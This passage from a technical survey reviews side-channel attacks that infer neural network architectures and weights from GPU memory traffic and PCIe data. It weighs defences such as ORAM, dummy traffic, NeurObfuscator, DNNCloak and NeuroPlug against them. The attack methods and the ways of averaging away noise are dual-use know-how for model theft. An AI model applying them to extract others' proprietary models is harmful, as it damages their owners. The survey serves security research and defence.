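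At every step, the attacker must know which input each weight multiplies. With 64 input channels, a 3 × 3 filter adds up 576 products for each output and a 5 × 5 filter adds up 1,600. An attacker who assumes the wrong filter size will soon compare the recordings with the wrong sums.

Qaiss and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the exact architecture. They argue that architectures are often public or easily inferred, and cite DeepSniffer as one example. Public architectures are common, but DeepSniffer does not show that architectures are easily inferred, because it leaves an enormous number of possible dimensions.

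Recovering the weights was difficult even with the exact architecture and noise-free recordings. An eight-layer network took 5,000 recordings to reach the original's accuracy, and VGG-11 took 20,000. For ResNet-18, 200,000 recordings and more than $5,000 of computing were not enough to recover all the layers. Noise made the task far harder. In a simulation with realistic noise and more than 12 million recordings, the attack got 33.9% of the weights right in the first layer of another network, EfficientNet-B0, and 1.7% in the second.

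As with dimensions, approximating the weights was much easier than recovering them exactly. The 5,000 recordings were enough to restore the eight-layer network's accuracy, but even 150,000 did not give its exact weights.

Recovering only some of a network's weights also helps an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and trained the rest themselves. The more layers they had recovered, the less training data they needed and the better their adversarial images transferred to the victim. All the networks in this comparison had the right architecture, so the improvement came from the weights. DeepSniffer's substitutes used no stolen weights, so they did not have this benefit.

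Weight recovery might also help correct an approximate architecture. Qaiss and colleagues found that an attacker can tell when a layer's recovery has failed, because the best guess no longer matches the recordings much better than the others. A wrong filter size should have a similar effect, so an attacker could test the options one layer at a time, as GANRED does. They did not try this, and with realistic noise it would probably fail after the first layer or two.

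An attacker who can read the data on the PCIe link does not need these estimates. *Hermes Attack* (2020) used this data to rebuild networks, including VGG and ResNet models, with exactly the same accuracy as the originals.

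## Defences that hide or falsify memory volumes

Encrypting a network's data does not hide how much of it moves to and from memory. In counter mode, a common form of memory encryption, the processor combines each byte with one byte of a secret pad, so the encrypted data are the same length as the original. *DNNCloak* (Che and Wang, 2022) reports that full encryption also increased the time spent on memory accesses by an average of 59% in simulations of four networks.

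A defender has to change the memory traffic to hide the volumes. Most published methods need new hardware and target specialised accelerators, but one, NeurObfuscator, uses only software and runs on ordinary GPUs.

### Oblivious RAM and shuffling

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which addresses a program uses. For every block of data the program requests, the memory controller accesses several, then stores the requested block in a new location. An observer can't tell whether two requests were for the same block, and so can't use read-after-write patterns to infer which layers are connected. According to Hu and colleagues, ORAM can use up to ten times the memory bandwidth, which they consider impractical for GPUs. Liu and colleagues, who restated the ReverseCNN attack, say the number of accesses per request also grows with the size of the memory, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number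 of addresses.

ORAM alone doesn't hide how many requests a program makes. Suppose blocks are 64 bytes long and the controller moves ten blocks for each request. ResNet-18's first ReLU reads 50,176 blocks and writes the same number, so an observer counts 1,003,520 transfers. An attacker who knows the factor of ten and when the ReLU started and finished can divide the count by ten and halve the result to get the size of the feature map in blocks. To hide the number of requests, the defender would also have to add dummy requests, which would further increase memory traffic.

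Liu and colleagues propose something cheaper for accelerators. Their scheme shuffles only the addresses in use around each layer boundary, at most 64 to 512 at a time depending on the setting. In the simplest kind of shuffle, the processor reads these addresses in order and then writes them back in order with the contents secretly rearranged, so every rearrangement looks the same from outside. The scheme also randomises the layout of the whole memory once, when the software is compiled, and adds dummy accesses to the shuffled areas. ReverseCNN's exact equations then become upper limits:

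F_in + W ≤ number of addresses read

F_out ≤ number of addresses written

Including dummy accesses, the scheme increased memory accesses by an average of 4% at the smallest setting and 39% at the largest. There were between one and eight candidate architectures without the defence, and each doubling of the defence's limit on shuffled addresses multiplied that number by a roughly constant factor.

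The test networks were small, with four to eight layers and images at most 64 pixels wide. In a larger network, the shuffled area is a smaller part of each layer, which lowers the relative overhead but also the attacker's relative uncertainty. For a 56 × 56 × 64 feature map, 512 addresses are about 0.3% of the total, so shuffling them barely hinders an attacker who needs only a rough size.

### Dummy traffic

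Random dummy traffic does little to protect the order of the layers, since DeepSniffer's layer error rate reached only 0.16 in the noise test. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safe defence must raise the rate close to 1 or higher.

Dummy reads could protect sizes better if they brought every ReLU up to the same volume. The 17 ReLUs in ResNet-18 together read about 9.2 MB for one image. Raising each to the 3.2 MB of the largest would bring the total to 54.6 MB, or 5.9 times as much. Repeating the measurement would not help the attacker, because every ReLU would read the same volume on every run.

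Dummy accesses hide the real volume only if the attacker can't tell them from real ones. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) gives an example in which a defence adds 784 dummy writes to the 1,568 real writes of a small VGG-16's first layer. The next layer never reads the dummy data, so an attacker who sees the addresses can discard those writes.

Hu and colleagues suggest adding fake read-after-write accesses instead, to make the connections between layers harder to identify. Che and Wang doubt that the overhead would be acceptable, because every real connection produces many such reads and it would take enough fake ones to hide them.

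### Changing the network without changing its output

NeurObfuscator, a tool Li and colleagues built, runs a different network that gives the same answers as the original, so even perfectly accurate measurements can lead an attacker to the wrong architecture.

Layer widening shows how this is possible. Take one pixel and a layer with two output channels, whose values after ReLU are 5 and 3. The next layer multiplies them by 4 and 1 and adds the results:

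4 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 23

To widen the first layer, the tool gives it a third output channel with the same weights as the first, so the new channel also has the value 5. The next layer then divides its old weight of 4 between the two copies:

2 × 5 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 23

The output is unchanged, but the feature map between the layers is 50% larger. Widening a 56 × 56 × 64 feature map by a quarter, to 80 channels, increases its size from 200,704 numbers to 250,880, and a ReLU would actually read all of them. An attacker who accepted only channel counts that are multiples of 64, up to 2,048, would reject the actual height of 56 and be left with 28 × 28 × 320 or 14 × 14 × 1,280.

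NeurObfuscator can also enlarge filters by surrounding them with zeros, add feature maps full of zeros, and change the schedule, which is the way the GPU divides a convolution into smaller pieces of work. Li and colleagues tested these changes on a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels and the layer before it, using their random-forest predictor as the attacker:

| Change | Dimension error rate | Extra running time |
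|---|---|---|
| Widening the previous layer from 64 to 80 channels | 1.20 | 4% |
| Enlarging the previous layer's filters from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 | 0.88 | 5% |
| Adding zeros to a layer's output twice | 0.42 | 4% |
| Changing the schedule (best random trials) | above 1.0 | 1% |
| Best combination found | 2.51 | 2% |

With the best combination, the predictor read the layer as having 207 input and 93 output channels, which gives

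|207 − 64| / 64 + |93 − 128| / 128 = 2.23 + 0.27 ≈ 2.51

Allowing more time brought diminishing returns. At 20% extra, the predictor's answer was 141 and 413 channels, an error rate of 3.43.

Much of this error comes from the predictor's own mistakes. If it had correctly estimated the widened network's size, as 80 input and 128 output channels, the error rate would have been 0.25 instead of 1.20. The predictor had probably learned little about convolutions that run in unusual ways. NeurObfuscator also uses an automated search to choose the combinations that mislead this predictor most. A different predictor, or one trained on altered networks, might make smaller errors.

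Changing the schedule or adding zeros inside a convolution should not affect DeepSniffer's size estimates, since neither changes what a separate ReLU reads. Selective fusion, another of NeurObfuscator's changes, may even help DeepSniffer. It stops the compiler from merging some ReLUs and batch normalisations into the convolutions before them. This adds layers to the trace, with about 15% overhead for each convolution, but it also keeps separate ReLUs that ordinary fusion would remove.

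### Changing the order of the layers

NeurObfuscator can also disguise the layer sequence. It can split one convolution into several and concatenate or add their outputs, insert a convolution that passes its input through unchanged, or compute an extra branch whose weights are all zero and add the result to the original feature map. For ResNet-18, combining these changes with selective fusion added 2% to the running time and left the recovered sequence 44 edits away from the original. The layer error rate was 2.44, because the predicted sequence was much longer than the true one.

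Ahmadi and colleagues found that an attacker can learn to undo much of this obfuscation. Their attack, NeuroUnlock, requires a copy of the obfuscation tool. They ran the tool on 2,000 random networks and trained a translation model to turn each altered sequence back into the original. On other networks running on an RTX 2080 Ti, the model cut the layer error rate by 52% on average. They assumed that the attacker already had the correct dimensions, so they did not test whether an attacker can undo layer widening.

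The NeuroUnlock paper attributes the weakness to the obfuscation tool's predictable choices. It proposes a version called ReDLock, which picks the number and type of changes at random, and reports that this version is 2.16 times as resistant to the NeuroUnlock attack.

### DNNCloak and SparseLock

DNNCloak, a hardware design for accelerators, divides each convolution into sublayers, 32 on average in the default setting. Each sublayer reads the previous one's partial result, adds its own part and writes the result out again, which creates false layer boundaries. The accelerator also keeps a random share of each feature map in a small on-chip buffer, so the volume on the bus is smaller than the feature map's true size. Dummy accesses make pooling as memory-intensive as convolution. Che and Wang measured about 32 accesses per millisecond for pooling and 95 for convolution without dummy accesses.

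DNNCloak raised the number of possible layer structures for AlexNet from 24 to 1.28 × 10¹³. Total memory access time fell to 86% of the unprotected network's, but only because DNNCloak also prunes 40% of the weights. Without pruning, access time rose by 26%. These results come from a memory simulator.

*SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) compresses and encrypts a network's data and packs them into bins of 60 kB. The accelerator always reads or writes a whole bin, so an observer sees only multiples of 60 kB. This hides small layers better than large ones. An uncompressed 7 × 7 × 512 feature map fills less than two bins, so rounding up to whole bins could increase its apparent size considerably. The first feature map of ResNet-18 fills more than 50 bins, so rounding would add at most about 2%. For large layers, the protection therefore depends on compression, which changes the volume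 by an amount the attacker doesn't know.

The paper reports that the defence leaves 5.2 × 10⁹⁸ possible architectures for VGG-16, compared with the 40 to 70 that the HuffDuff attack leaves without a defence. In simulation, the accelerator ran 1.7 times as fast as an unprotected one, again because compression reduces the traffic.

### Removing added noise

In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that most earlier defences share a weakness. If X is the true volume and N is the noise, the observer sees

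Y = X + N

The true volume X is the same on every run, so the attacker can measure the noisy volume Y many times. If the noise sometimes falls to zero, the smallest measurement is X. Otherwise, the average measurement approaches X plus the average noise, and the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 5,000, averaging 10,000 runs reduces the error to about 50.

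The attacker then has to find the average noise. If the designers built it into the hardware as a constant, an employee could leak it. The authors cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design except the key is public. In their example, the average noise is 22,400. Measurements for a feature map of 200,704 numbers would average 223,104, and subtracting the constant would give the exact size.

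An attacker who knows the constant only roughly can use a third method, checking which sizes are multiples of a large square. Suppose the attacker has narrowed the size to between 199,704 and 201,704. Only one number in that range, 200,704, is a multiple of 56², and only three are multiples of 28².

The authors report using these three methods to break every earlier defence they examined, including NeurObfuscator and DNNCloak, in at most 60,000 runs. They estimate that this would take eight to ten hours on a real chip. In DNNCloak, for instance, each sublayer copies out results that have not changed since the previous sublayer. If the accelerator encrypts both copies with the same key, an observer can spot the repetition even in encrypted data and discard the false boundaries.

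The argument is less convincing against NeurObfuscator. A layer it widens really has more channels, so averaging more measurements only confirms the larger number. To undo the change, the attacker has to guess how the tool altered the network, as NeuroUnlock does for the layer sequence. The argument also doesn't apply to padding every layer to the same total, because the added amount then depends on X.

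### Multiplying the volume by an unknown factor

NeuroPlug's own design multiplies the volume as well as adding to it:

Y = CX + N

C is the compressed size of the data as a fraction of their original size. It depends on the weights and the image, so no engineer can leak it in advance, and the attacker can't average it away without knowing how it varies. The noise consists of a secret constant α, stored with the encrypted model, and a random part. Even if the attacker removes the random part, the true size is

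X = (Y − α) / C

and C is still unknown. Across nine well-known image classifiers, the authors found that compression reduced the data by factors of 1.5 to 40. Suppose that an attacker knows α and finds that Y − α is 100,352 bytes. The original could be anything from 150,528 to 4,014,080 bytes, or 37,632 to 1,003,520 numbers at four bytes each. Of ResNet-18's five feature map sizes, only the smallest lies outside that range.

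To estimate how many guesses an attacker would need, the authors assume that the attacker knows how compression ratios are distributed in similar networks. The attacker can then calculate how likely each value of X is, using the Mellin transform, an integral transform that turns the distribution of a product into a simple multiplication:

M(X) = M(Y − α) × M(1 / C)

The attacker excludes sizes that aren't multiples of a square and tries the rest in order of probability. If the true size of layer i is number r_i on the list, the search space for the whole network is

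r₁ × r₂ × … × r_L

For VGG-16, the search space is about 10⁷⁰ guesses, compared with 10²⁶ for the same noise without compression. Spread evenly over the network's 16 layers with weights, that is about 24,000 guesses per layer instead of 42. NeuroPlug reports about 10¹⁹⁶ for ResNet-18. These figures depend on how the guesses are counted. SparseLock, an earlier paper by the same authors, gives VGG-16 a larger search space than NeuroPlug does, although NeuroPlug is meant to be the stronger defence.

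The first layer is the easiest to attack, because an attacker who supplies the image can estimate how well it compresses. NeuroPlug therefore adds dummy data there before compressing. It also processes every bin in the same time, so running time does not reveal how much real data the bin contains.

The performance and memory traffic figures come from simulations of an accelerator and its memory, in which NeuroPlug was about 15% faster than DNNCloak. The team also laid out the extra circuits for a 28-nanometre chip but did not build it. The circuits take up about 1.6 square millimetres, which the team calls modest, but they would enlarge the 5.5-square-millimetre accelerator by nearly 30%.

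How closely the traffic still follows the hidden architecture matters more to an attacker who needs only approximate sizes. The two papers report these correlations between memory traffic and the architecture's parameters, where 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly:

| Defence | Correlation |
|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.959 |
| DNNCloak | 0.923 |
| SparseLock | 0.566 |
| NeuroPlug | 0.243 |
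| Random data | 0.211 |

DNNCloak multiplies the number of candidates for AlexNet by more than 10¹¹, yet larger layers evidently still produce more traffic. NeuroPlug's traffic comes close to random data. All these measurements, including those of the competing designs, were made for the NeuroPlug and SparseLock papers.

### Recent defences and GPU confidential computing

Newer defences mostly protect the weights. *MACPruning* (2025) aims to stop attackers from recovering weights through side channels, and *CloakLM* rearranges a language model's data in GPU memory to make stealing it harder. In their survey, Mohammadi and colleagues list nine types of defence and match them to attacks that use power, electromagnetic signals, timing, caches or switching between programs, but they match none to attacks that use off-chip memory traffic.

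Confidential computing, the most widely available protection on current GPUs, hides the contents of data but not necessarily their volume. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, it encrypts copies over the PCIe link, the commands that launch GPU kernels, and traffic between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Each kernel launch has a fixed overhead, while the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs grows with the amount of traffic.

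Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not, but that the newer B100, a Blackwell GPU, does. *CloakLM* states that both generations keep the weights unencrypted and only control which software can access them, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. NVIDIA documents memory encryption for one Blackwell card with external memory chips, so the answer may depend on the card.

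The disagreement matters little for DeepSniffer, because encryption would not change the number of bytes transferred. The packaging is a greater obstacle. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that probing memory inside the GPU package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. It also concludes that encrypting the memory and PCIe buses makes attacks like DeepSniffer "more challenging". That is true of attacks that read the data, but an observer can still count transfers on an encrypted bus.

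The PCIe link remains easier to reach. The encryption method, AES-GCM, produces output as long as its input plus a short authentication tag, so an observer could still see the sizes of the image and the list of scores unless the driver pads or combines the copies. The timing of launch commands might also show when some GPU kernels start. Confidential computing is more effective against an attacker without physical access, because it disables the performance counters that supplied DeepSniffer's volumes.

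### When approximate dimensions are enough

DeepSniffer's adversarial attack succeeded 75.9% of the time with four sets of wrong dimensions. A defence that hides only the sizes would still reveal the order of the layers and their connections. The attacker could then fill in common dimensions, such as 64 channels in the first stage, doubling in each later stage. These guesses might be better than DeepSniffer's random choices for an ordinary ResNet but could be much worse for an unusual private network. No one has tested either case.

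Even hiding every memory volume would not fully conceal the order of the layers. Li and colleagues trained sequence predictors on running times alone. On random networks, the layer error rate was between 0.08 and 0.13 for small images and between 0.18 and 0.30 for ImageNet-sized images. These predictors did worse on well-known ImageNet classifiers, so running time is a weaker signal than memory traffic but still useful.

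The most relevant defences against this kind of attack disguise the layers and their connections. ORAM hides the connections but adds more overhead than most GPU users would accept. NeuroPlug obscures the boundaries between layers, but an observer can still detect a shortcut because the accelerator has to read an old feature map again. NeurObfuscator and ReDLock change the layer sequence and work on existing GPUs, so they are the most practical options for a device already in use.

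Li and colleagues left the effect of obfuscation on adversarial attacks to future work. Ahmadi and colleagues later measured it on a VGG-11 for small images. Attacks based on the architecture that NeuroUnlock recovered had a success rate 51.7% higher on average than attacks based on the obfuscated one. Disguising the sequence therefore makes adversarial attacks less effective until the attacker learns to reverse the disguise. The search spaces reported for DNNCloak, SparseLock and NeuroPlug do not measure this effect, because a size that is 1% wrong counts as a failure just as much as one that is ten times too large.
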